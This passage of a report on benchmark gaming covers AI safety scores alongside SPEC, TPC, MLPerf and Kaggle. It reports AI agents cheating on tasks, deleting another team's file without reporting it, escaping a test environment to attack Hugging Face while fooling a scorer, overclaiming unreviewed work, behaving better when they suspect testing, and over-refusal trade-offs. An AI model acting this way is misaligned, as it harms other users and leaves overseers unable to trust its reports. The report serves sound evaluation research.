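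The choice of formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Suppose model A gets 60 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions right and always gives 60 percent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model B gets 90 percent right but always gives 80 percent confidence. It is less well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.10, because it is right more often. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between Brier scores and accuracy, but only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

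One objection is that a safety score can reflect a real benefit even if the improvement came from greater general capability. People are better off using a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the reason. The charge of safetywashing is about who deserves credit, and about where research money goes if companies can claim credit for gains they would have made anyway.

The correlations also come from models of very different sizes, including one with half a billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Across such a range, capability will largely determine scores on almost any test that requires a model to understand the question. A buyer choosing between two leading models cares about differences at similar capability, and a correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variation in rank unexplained.

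A low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random scores would have a correlation near zero. The sycophancy test correlates with capability about as strongly as Chatbot Arena does, but in the opposite direction.

*最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs on cybersecurity tasks. The institute concluded that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains a model, including its alignment training, and not just on capability. A cheating rate may therefore be harder to improve through scale alone than a TruthfulQA score, but five models are too few to repeat Ren and colleagues' calculation.

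### A model that refuses everything

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test of harmful compliance but would be useless. So testers also have to send harmless requests and count how many the model refuses. Harmless questions that look dangerous are especially useful, such as which cleaning products not to mix.

Suppose a filter gives each request a danger rating, and the model refuses anything above a threshold. When tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the model answers 100 of the harmful ones and refuses 20 of the harmless ones. The developer lowers the threshold, and the model now answers only 30 harmful requests but refuses 120 harmless ones. The share of harmful requests it answers has fallen from 10 to 3 percent, although the filter is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

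Whether that is a good trade depends on how common harmful requests are. If they make up one in 1,000, then in a million requests the lower threshold stops 70 more harmful answers and refuses about 100,000 more harmless questions, about 1,400 for each harmful answer it stops. That might be acceptable for biological weapons but not for most topics. In actual use, the threshold would refuse fewer harmless questions if those in the test were more suspicious-looking than usual.

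A model can mishandle harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and better judgement reduces one of these errors without increasing the other. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that it handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the models in its next release resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) less well than before, and that it adjusted the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. That may have been the right decision, but an improved jailbreak score after such a change could come from better judgement or just from more refusals, so both error rates are needed to interpret it.

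Cheating rates have the same weakness, because an agent that gives up at once never cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) avoids this by reporting the share of tasks passed and the share solved without cheating, both of which would be zero for an agent that gave up. The 22 models it tested on cybersecurity tasks passed 41.5 percent on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating.

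### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, matters for safety scores because the model may behave better as a result. *I think you're testing me* (Nolan, 2025) reports that during tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told researchers that it thought they were testing it and would prefer that they be honest about it.

Newer models also show signs of evaluation awareness. Forkast reports that the safety lab Apollo Research found it in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in November, covers its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, the newer model showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, although the two scored similarly on most alignment tests. He argues that the similar scores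 should worry readers because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises 41 percent of tests, its measured rate is 5.9 percent. If a later version recognises 80 percent, the measured rate falls to 2 percent, but users whom the model never mistakes for testers still see misbehaviour in 10 percent of runs. The whole improvement is score inflation, which can happen without anyone intending it.

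These numbers are calculated for the worst case. A model may suspect that it is being tested, and even say so, without changing its behaviour. It may also notice a test without mentioning it, so counts of voiced suspicion can be too low. To measure the effect of suspicion on behaviour, researchers would need to compare how a model handles versions of the same task that differ only in how much they resemble a test.

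Kouremetis's experiment had a similar design but varied the instructions. Each of the 22 models attempted 23 tasks under three prompts, for 1,518 runs in all. The cheating rate was 33.0 percent with no warning and 8.5 percent with the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant automatic failure. The tasks were the same, so the prompt probably caused most of the drop, although four models cheated more after a warning. The study did not measure evaluation awareness, but it shows that a few sentences in a prompt can change a safety score by about three quarters.

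OpenAI now attaches a similar caution to its own results. In a change log for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh the lack of observed failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

### AILuminate

MLCommons, which also runs the MLPerf speed tests, released AILuminate in December 2024. It tests general-purpose chat systems on twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, privacy violations and unqualified medical advice. Each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* A group of AI models judges whether each response breaks the benchmark's written guidelines.

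According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a system is graded Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent by the share of its responses that fail the test. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Mattson says he wanted grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". The grades are mostly relative. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes a comparison with openly available models of at most 15 billion parameters. A good grade therefore means that a system compares well with fairly small models, but it doesn't show that failures are rare enough for a particular use.

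A developer could improve its grade in several ways without making its system much safer:

- **Refusing more.** Only harmful responses count against the grade, so a system that refused everything should get the top one.
- **Satisfying the judges.** MLCommons acknowledges that automatic judging adds noise. A developer that trained its model against a similar judge might produce answers that pass although a person would object to them.
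- **Learning the style of the prompts.** The hidden prompts stop a developer from memorising the official test. But a model could still learn how such prompts tend to be worded from the practice set, and then fail when real users put the same request differently.

Training on the practice prompts makes a model safer if it learns from them to refuse help with fraud in general. Such a model should do equally well on the hidden prompts and on requests from real users. A model that has learned only the prompts' style should do well on the practice and hidden prompts but worse on real requests.

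A developer can also add a filter. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that AILuminate can test a model alone or a complete system with moderation filters. A filter protects the people who use that system, but a buyer can learn little from the system's grade about the same model without the filter.

The ordinary test also leaves out deliberate attacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good in normal use, but that every model tested did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it. MLCommons has a draft jailbreak benchmark that measures this drop. The drop is useful alongside the ordinary score because it should be larger for a model that has learned only to refuse plainly worded requests than for one that refuses because a request is harmful.

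### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, publishes results on 17 safety benchmarks and keeps the test items private. Its reward-hacking test, which has attracted the most attention, places agents in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using and filed no report.

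| Model | Developer | Cheating rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller differences may be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, ending just below Gemini 4 Neon's score.

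The average can also hide where a model fails. An agent that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4.0 percent, the same as one that cheated in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. The first agent would be a bad choice for work resembling that one scenario but a good choice for other work. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so buyers can check where an agent cheats.

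A model's cheating rate also depends on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs by UK AISI, the British institute, but exceeded its scope in 48 percent of cases on OpenAI's own test, which deliberately included impossible tasks. The two tests also define cheating differently. UK AISI counts any action outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules, and treats its results as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases. Buyers should therefore compare models only on the same test.

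The cheating rate doesn't measure how much damage the cheating does. According to The Decoder, the institute warns that more capable models could cause more harm and be harder to catch, even if they cheat no more often.

Developers could lower this score without making their agents more trustworthy, for example by training them on situations like those in Gray Swan's 11 test environments. The agents might then cheat less in those situations but find other shortcuts elsewhere. Something similar happened in Kouremetis's experiment. Stricter prompts reduced cheating overall, but the cheating that remained shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure.

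An agent can also mislead its user without breaking a rule. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on reviewing collections of files. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those, or about half of all runs, it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs where they overclaimed as in runs where they covered every file. Mowshowitz relays that GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate in the tracker, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A buyer who looked only at the cheating rate would miss this, though it doesn't show that OpenAI reduced cheating at the expense of complete reporting.

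The tracker's other benchmarks help, because they rank the models differently. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Even these scores depend on whether Gray Swan counts single or repeated attempts. Its testers got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse in 1.4 percent of single attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, but Gray Swan found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

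Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its sales page offers attack findings that customers can use in training. A customer might learn what kinds of attack Gray Swan favours without seeing any private test items, although there is no sign that any customer has gained an advantage this way. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators working inside AI companies should have no other significant business with them. The same concern applies to Gray Swan's public tracker, although that is a different arrangement.

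### The case for safety targets

A safety benchmark is usually meant to shift priorities, which is an unwanted side effect of most other benchmarks. AI companies already earn money from capable models, and by Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning this can draw effort away from safety. Rewarding safety as well could therefore correct the imbalance.

OpenAI's response to an incident in July 2026 is the clearest example. Its agents were taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym when they escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Pursuing a capability score had itself caused harm. OpenAI then built the test on which GPT-6 Astra scored zero. Because the company chose both the test and the fault,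 the zero is weak evidence about faults that nobody had noticed. It is reasonable evidence that a company can reduce a specific problem once it measures it.

Reducing minor cheating may also prevent worse behaviour. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Cawley's (2026) headline about Gray Swan's results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes the same connection. If it holds, stopping models from learning to cheat would help prevent serious misbehaviour as well as improve their scores, though teaching them only to avoid the cheating in a benchmark might improve just the scores.

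Safety goals can also conflict. The AI Index reports that, in recent studies, training to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A company that trains a model to raise one published score could therefore make it worse on qualities that have no published score. Publishing several scores makes this easier to see, but only for the qualities those scores measure.

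So far, the evidence that safety scores have been captured is much weaker than the evidence for coding benchmarks. Ren and colleagues showed that some scores can mislead, but did not show that developers had tuned their models to them. The equivalent of GSM1k would be a new set of harmful and harmless requests, written to AILuminate's specification by people with no connection to MLCommons. If one model did much worse on the new set than on the official prompts, and other models did not, that would be good evidence that its official score was inflated. Evidence that safety scores had shifted a company's priorities in a harmful way would have to come from inside the company. It might show, for example, that the company dropped work on a known fault because fixing it didn't affect any benchmark score.

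User reports are another possible check. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4 percent of them as overeagerness and 6.0 percent as reward hacking. The complaints are unverified, the categories overlap, and popular models will attract more complaints, so the totals can't be used to rank models. But if cheating rates on the tracker fell steadily while complaints per user stayed the same, there would be reason to doubt the scores. The December 2026 rates are a useful baseline for that comparison because Gray Swan measured them before any developer could aim for a place in the public ranking.

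## Do rules, disclosure and audits keep a benchmark informative?

Gray Swan runs the tests for its tracker itself, but most older industry benchmarks have companies test their own products. SPEC does this for processors, the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) for databases, and MLCommons for AI hardware in its MLPerf suites. All three bodies consist largely of companies whose products are being ranked, and each has had to decide what entrants may do, what they must publish and who checks it.

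### Base and peak scores

By 1993 vendors were competing over compiler settings as well as compilers. One vendor set 18 parameters for a single program in SPEC's 1992 suite, and chose different settings for each of the other programs. Some settings specified which subroutines the compiler should inline, and others let it make assumptions that could crash a program if they were false. Mashey compared this tuning to testing an ordinary car with a professional driver, a closed track and rocket fuel. Few customers had the time or skill to do it for their own software.

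SPEC responded with baseline rules, which it describes as an attempt to limit the use of "esoteric compiler technology" on a generally applicable benchmark. The 2026 suites still require a base score, for which testers compile every program in a suite with a common set of optimisations. Testers may also publish a peak score, for which they can choose settings for each program. A buyer who compiles everything the same way can ignore the peak score, and the gap between the two gives a rough idea of how much program-by-program tuning raises the score.

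The base rule did not stop the tricks that distorted the composite most. Sun's score of 8,176 on art came from a base run. A setting applied to all fourteen programs can still switch on an optimisation that affects only one, because only that program contains the pattern that triggers it. The rule limits what testers do by hand, but vendors can still build such optimisations into the compiler.

### The 2026 definition of a benchmark special

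SPEC regulates the compiler itself by banning benchmark specials. Its rules for 2026 define a benchmark special as a performance method fitted so "artificially or narrowly" to a benchmark that real programs by other authors could not be expected to benefit, and then give four tests, A to D.

Under test A, a method is a special if it recognises the benchmark by something specific to SPEC, such as a name or file path. It is also a special if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's code or data, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. The compiler that searched for the name "DONGARRA" would fail this test if it did the same with a SPEC program. The xalancbmk ruling was made for much the same reason, since it objected to prior knowledge of SPEC's code and data.

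Test B counts a method as legitimate if it speeds up at least one independent real program by more than 1.75 percent. The tester compares the median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten with it off. If a method meets both A and B, or neither, SPEC uses judgement. Test C lists signs of a special, such as conditions so specific that no real program would reasonably meet them. Test D lists signs of a legitimate method, such as gains on very different code or acceptance into a community compiler.

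McCalpin asked how general an optimisation must be. Test B requires it to speed up only one real program, which is more lenient than Weicker's 1995 criterion that similar programs benefit in a similar way. If time-skewing made swim 4.6 times faster and one real ocean model 2 percent faster, it would pass test B, although almost none of the benchmark gain carried over to the real program.

The 1.75 percent threshold guards against noise. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 percent, the difference between two medians of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percent. A useless optimisation would then pass by luck roughly once in 2,000 tries. SPEC could catch most of those by repeating the test, since it must be able to review the program and its inputs.

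SPEC has no independent auditors for these suites. Its rules rely on the tester's honesty, require enough disclosure for others to reproduce the result, and encourage peer review before publication. A vendor may publish a result without SPEC's review if it follows the rules. If it seems to have broken them, SPEC can investigate, demand a new run, or ask for an optimisation to be made more general.

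Reproducing a score is a good check against false reports, but it doesn't reveal whether a compiler has an optimisation tailored to the benchmark. Anyone who bought the right server and Intel's compiler could have repeated the inflated xalancbmk results. Buyers had already been able to use those results when SPEC ruled against the optimisation.

### TPC-A and the price of a transaction

The TPC was founded because vendors had been making up their own rules. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others anonymously published a test called DebitCredit, which simulates customers using cash machines. Vendors often deleted the test's key requirements to get better results, according to the council's own history, *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998). In 1988 the analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the council, and it published its first benchmark,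 TPC-A, the next year.

TPC-A measures how many simple bank transactions a system completes per second, and 90 percent of them must finish within two seconds. Each result comes with a full disclosure report containing the test data and with a second metric, the price of the whole system divided by its transactions per second. TPC's *Sun Starfire Enterprise 10000 using Oracle8i* (1999), a report on a later test, explains that the TPC bars individually negotiated discounts to keep prices realistic.

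A buyer can still raise an HPL score by paying for a larger machine. Reporting price alongside speed, as TPC-A did, addresses this weakness. The first TPC-A result was 33 transactions per second at $25,500 per transaction per second, or about $840,000 in total. The record was 3,692 at $4,873, or about $18 million. Speed rose 111-fold, but speed per dollar rose only about fivefold.

However, price does not reveal score inflation, because a trick that doubles the number of transactions on the same machine also halves the price of each one. Shanley concedes that real performance did not rise 111-fold, partly because the first entrants had barely tuned their systems and later ones had learned how to do well on the benchmark.

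### Discrete transactions

In 1992 Oracle introduced an option called discrete transactions. Its database normally keeps the old value of any record it changes, so that a long query that began earlier can still read consistent data. A discrete transaction saves work by holding its changes in memory until it finishes, then writing them over the old data without keeping the old values.

Levine (1992), in *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"*, described the drawbacks of discrete transactions. A discrete transaction cannot read its own changes or alter the same block of data twice, and a long query that needs an overwritten value fails. TPC-A requires the account balance after each update. A discrete transaction cannot look up that balance in the ordinary way, so the testers retrieved it with a trigger, a routine that the database runs automatically.

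Levine worked for Tandem, a competitor, but he took his description of the limits largely from Oracle's manual. He reported that one computer's score on TPC-B, a version of the test without terminals or a network, rose from 153 to 315 transactions per second. Some of that gain came from other changes, including a faster way to find accounts.

The dispute became public in April 1993, when a consulting firm, the Standish Group, accused Oracle of adding the option solely to inflate its TPC-A results. According to Tech Monitor, the firm said the option kept just enough of the database's integrity features to run the benchmark. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, and Shanley partly accepts this, because no rule mentioned benchmark specials. The disputed results had also passed an audit, since auditors can only check whether an entrant has followed the existing rules.

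In September 1993, the TPC banned any product, technology or pricing whose main purpose was to improve TPC results without a corresponding use in real applications. It also required certified auditors to approve every result before publication, so that a vendor could no longer advertise a bad result for months while rivals challenged it. The ban took effect in June 1994, and by October Oracle had withdrawn all its results rather than test whether the option complied.

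The ban therefore worked in this case without anyone having to apply it, and the TPC never ruled on whether discrete transactions were a benchmark special. But the ban took effect 22 months after Levine publicly explained the problem.

*Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007), a recollection from the computer maker DEC, says that DEC pushed hard for the ban because it could not think of a real application for the option. Some features of DEC's own competing database were also inspired by TPC tests and had fairly narrow uses, but DEC's standard was that a feature had to help at least one class of real applications. DEC also sold computers that ran Oracle's database, and Tech Monitor lists DEC among the companies whose results used discrete transactions.

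### How precomputed answers broke TPC-D

TPC-D, released in 1994, tested the long queries that companies use to analyse their records. Suppose a database holds a billion sales and a query asks for the total in each of 200 countries. The database would normally read a billion rows, but if it has already stored the totals, in a "materialized view", it reads only 200.

TPC-D's queries were public, so vendors knew which totals to store in advance. In November 1998 Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, offered $1 million to anyone who could get Microsoft's database to run the benchmark's fifth query at 1 percent of Oracle's speed. Oracle had run the query in 71 seconds on a terabyte of data. Otey's *All's Fair?* (1999) points out that Oracle had picked a query that benefited from materialized views, which are stored query results. IBM then ran it in less than a second on a system that cost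 $6.1 million, while Oracle's cost $9.7 million, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *A Benchmark Battle Broadens* (1999).

The ban on benchmark specials did not cover materialized views, because they are useful outside the benchmark. An analyst quoted in Enterprise Systems Journal's *Materialized Views Bring Queries to New Heights* (1999) called them great for anyone who knows the queries in advance, but no help to people who keep asking new ones. Nambiar and Poess, in *The Making of TPC-DS*, credit TPC-D with spurring the development of such techniques. But a TPC-D score was now a poor measure of how fast a system could answer a new question.

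In April 1999 the TPC split the benchmark in two. TPC-R let vendors prepare for the queries, while TPC-H barred them from using knowledge of the queries to optimise the database. TPC-R attracted little interest, and the TPC retired it in 2006. TPC-H lasted, and its rule stopped vendors from storing the answers. But its queries were still public, and Nambiar and Poess, who worked for Hewlett-Packard and Oracle, acknowledge that engineers could tune the query-planning software for those queries.

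All this checking was expensive. Shanley writes that companies spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, running TPC tests. TPC-D had only 28 official results by early 1998, compared with about 300 for TPC-A over its lifetime. TPC-D was newer, but Shanley also attributes the low count to its cost and complexity. A strict benchmark may therefore give buyers more reliable results for fewer products.

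### MLPerf

A chip can do arithmetic faster at lower precision, but it may train a worse model. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) warns that the loss of accuracy may show up only late in training. The benchmark therefore measures how long a system takes to reach a quality target. For ResNet-50, the target was first 74.9 percent top-1 accuracy on ImageNet and later 75.9 percent.

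The target also prevents entrants from winning on processing speed alone. Large systems process photographs in bigger batches, which keeps more chips busy but can slow learning. ResNet-50 needed 64 passes through the data with batches of about 4,000, but could need more than 80 with batches of 16,000. A system that used the bigger batches to process photographs 1.5 times as fast would therefore finish training at most 1.2 times as fast.

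TOP500 protects HPL by prescribing 64-bit arithmetic. MLPerf lets entrants choose the precision if the model still reaches its target, so the benchmark doesn't block new number formats. In the June 2026 round, entrants used several methods of training with 4-bit numbers, according to MLCommons (2026). But a model could meet its target and still be worse in a way the target doesn't measure.

MLPerf has two divisions. In the closed division, entrants must use a model and training procedure mathematically equivalent to a reference version, and may adjust only certain settings. During the review, they may copy a rival's settings and resubmit, which reduces the advantage of a company that can afford a long search for good settings. In the open division, entrants may change the model or the training method.

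Under the MLCommons review rules, each entrant must examine at least one other submission and can object by citing the offending lines of code. If discussion fails, the entrants vote, and they may vote on their own submissions. The rules call this a "balance of interests". After publication, any member can challenge a result if correcting it would cut performance by more than 5 percent. According to *Benchmark Suite Results*, MLCommons sometimes modifies or invalidates published results and records the changes in a log.

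In 2022 the review committee accepted results from Qualcomm and its partners on a new object-detection test as previews in the open division. The same systems' ResNet-50 results appeared in the closed division. Qualcomm (2022) said that its software release schedule did not match the submission dates. The committee's discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a rival had objected. But labelling the results was more useful than hiding them, because buyers could see from the labels that they shouldn't compare these results directly with those in the closed division.

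MLPerf also replaces its tests often. None of the seven training tests in its first version remained in version 5.0, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) reports that version 5.1 replaced two more. One of the original seven used a dataset small enough to fit in memory, unlike those used by the industrial systems it was meant to represent.

In the six months between the benchmark's first two rounds, entrants' best results on 16 chips became 1.3 times as fast on average, even though the hardware had not changed and some targets had risen. Mattson and colleagues attribute part of this speedup to rule changes, but believe that vendors passed many of the improvements on to users.

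Optional disclosure has worked less well than the TPC's requirement, which got prices for every system. MLPerf lets entrants report power consumption, but in one round in 2025 only Lenovo did so, and IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* notes that this made comparison impossible.

### SPEC's test applied to a coding model

Suppose two companies each give a model extra training on tasks written in the style of a coding benchmark, and each model's score rises from 60 to 75 percent. An auditor could adapt test B to find out whether the training was a benchmark special. The auditor would need the versions of each model from before and after the extra training, and a set of independent tasks, such as 400 recent bugs from projects outside the benchmark. Each version would attempt the whole set ten times, and the auditor would take each version's median score.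 The results might look like this.

| | Before extra training (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, benchmark | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Model X, independent tasks | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| Model Y, independent tasks | 50 | 51 | 1 |

Both models pass, because even Y's success rate rose by 2 percent of its earlier value. But if the two sets of tasks measure the same ability, about 14 of Y's 15 points are score inflation. An AI version of the rule should therefore be based on the share of the gain that carries over from one set of tasks to the other, which is closer to what Weicker proposed.

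It would also need far more tasks. Ten runs average out the randomness in a model's answers, but not luck in the choice of tasks. If the two versions of Y get different results on 20 percent of 400 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a one-point gain may be due to chance. Reducing the error to half a point would take about 8,000 tasks. At an assumed $3 per attempt, ten runs of both versions would cost $480,000, compared with $24,000 for 400 tasks. That is within the range companies paid for TPC tests, but it doesn't include writing and checking 8,000 new tasks, which could cost more.

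Test A is harder to adapt because engineers can't switch off a model's memory of a test as they can a suspicious compiler optimisation. The models that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified, so they would all fail a literal reading of test A. But many would pass test B, because they can fix real software. Under SPEC's rules, such cases would be a matter of judgement, and an auditor without access to the training data would have little evidence to go on.

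### Auditing AI scores

Other parts of the older rules would carry over more easily. MLPerf's closed division fixes the procedure, while AI companies often test their models with different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts. A full disclosure report could list all of these, along with every private variant tested. Reporting the cost per completed task for AI agents would show when a company had raised its score by using more computing, as price per transaction did for databases. The TPC requires commercially available software, and a similar rule would have excluded the special version of Llama 4. MLPerf is less strict and accepts systems that customers can't yet get, but it labels them as previews or research. A similar label would at least have warned developers about that version of Llama 4.

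MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who advertises an MLPerf result without submitting it for review to say that it is unverified. AI companies could label the unverified scores they announce at launch in the same way, at almost no cost.

Independent testing of AI models is seldom an audit in the TPC's sense. Firms such as Artificial Analysis can measure a model or service without the developer's help, but this has limits. In a dispute over chip speed, IEEE Spectrum pointed out that Artificial Analysis queried different providers without controlling how they ran the workload. MLPerf controls the workload, but its reviewers are competitors. An AI audit would need an outsider with the kind of access that MLPerf's entrants give one another. The White House accord on outside evaluation could lead to such access if it covers training data and unpublished results.

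### When the scored companies write the rules

MLCommons's balance of interests is useful because competitors have the expertise and the motive to find fault. Levine and the people at DEC who pushed for the ban all worked for Oracle's rivals. Such a balance works less well when many members want the same thing. Companies that sold servers and database software wanted the TPC to publish TPC-B, which left out the network and the terminals. Opponents warned that this would produce artificially high speeds and low prices. Supporters replied that TPC-B better matched what their customers bought, and the TPC published it.

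AI companies might share an interest in keeping a flattering benchmark, since all their scores would fall if it were replaced. They are also unlikely to let rivals inspect their training data, so they couldn't police one another as MLPerf's entrants do. These are reasons to give buyers and independent researchers votes on the rules, and to have auditors bound by confidentiality inspect the training data.

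Someone would still have to pay those auditors. The evaluators' open letter would limit other business ties, but an auditor still has a reason to please a company that chooses and pays it. A benchmark's publisher could instead charge every entrant a fee and assign the auditors itself. Companies would then find it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, but any that disliked the arrangement could promote a different benchmark.

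## Do hidden tests and regular replacement keep a benchmark informative?

Developers cannot memorise the answers to a test they never see, or write code for one of its questions, so auditors have less to look for. But if developers can submit as often as they like and read their scores, they may still learn something about the hidden items. Years of records from the competition website Kaggle show how much this matters in practice.

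### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle splits each competition's test data into two parts, usually at random. Contestants submit predictions for all of it without knowing which items belong to which part. During the competition, Kaggle publishes scores on one part on a public leaderboard. Scores on the other, private part decide the winner, and contestants see them only after the deadline. A model tuned to the public part should do worse on the private one.

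*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. Of these, 34 were scored on plain accuracy, and the busiest of the 34 drew 35,247 submissions. In most of the 34, the average gap between the two scores was within 2 points of zero and favoured the private score about as often as the public one. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four busiest of these competitions, the gap was at most about one point.

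A stricter statistical check found signs of overfitting. Large gaps were more common than chance would explain, most of all among the top submissions and least among teams' first attempts. The effect was real in some competitions but too small to change which submissions ranked near the top.

Five competitions had larger gaps. One had not split its data randomly, and the other four had very little test data in at least one part. In one, the public part had only 90 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000. For a model with 80 percent accuracy, luck typically moves the score by about 4 points on 90 items and by 0.4 points on 10,000. Many AI tests are far smaller than that minimum, including SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems.

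*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic and warns that contestants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. Its examples are the competitions with the largest average gaps, so they can't show how common the problem is. A contest to detect the Higgs boson in physics data is a clearer example. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team leading the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise that score, and it finished eighth of nearly 2,000 participants.

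Kaggle contestants also know that the public score wins them nothing, so they have a reason not to tune their entries too closely to it. AI companies, by contrast, advertise the same scores they track during development. The Kaggle results are therefore better evidence for keeping a final hidden test than for reusing a public one.

### The Ladder

A publisher can also reveal less with each score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that changes a team's score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the old score. The example below uses a margin of 1 point and rounds scores to the nearest point.

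| Submission | Measured accuracy (%) | Accuracy to beat (%) | Score shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | none | 70 |
| 2 | 70.9 | 71 | 70 |
| 3 | 71.6 | 71 | 72 |
| 4 | 71.2 | 73 | 72 |
| 5 | 72.4 | 73 | 72 |
| 6 | 73.2 | 73 | 73 |

The team learns from submissions 2, 4 and 5 only that it has not improved enough. It can't tell that submission 5 was better than submission 4, so it can't build on small differences that may be due to luck. With ordinary scores, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes it ten times as large. With the Ladder, the same increase in submissions makes it about a quarter larger.

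Blum and Hardt simulated an attack that combines random guesses on a test with 4,000 public labels. Ordinary scores were badly inflated, while the Ladder's stayed close to the true values. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition with the Ladder and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Since that competition had little overfitting, the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm but not that it would have helped.

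The Ladder works less well on small tests. With 100 items and 100 submissions, the guaranteed bound on its error is on the order of 36 points, ignoring constants, too large to be useful. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that lets contestants overfit the Ladder severely when the test is small. The simplest version also assumes that each team has one account, but Baidu's ImageNet team used more than one. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping a separate ladder for each rank instead of each team.

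### Tests whose answers nobody has yet

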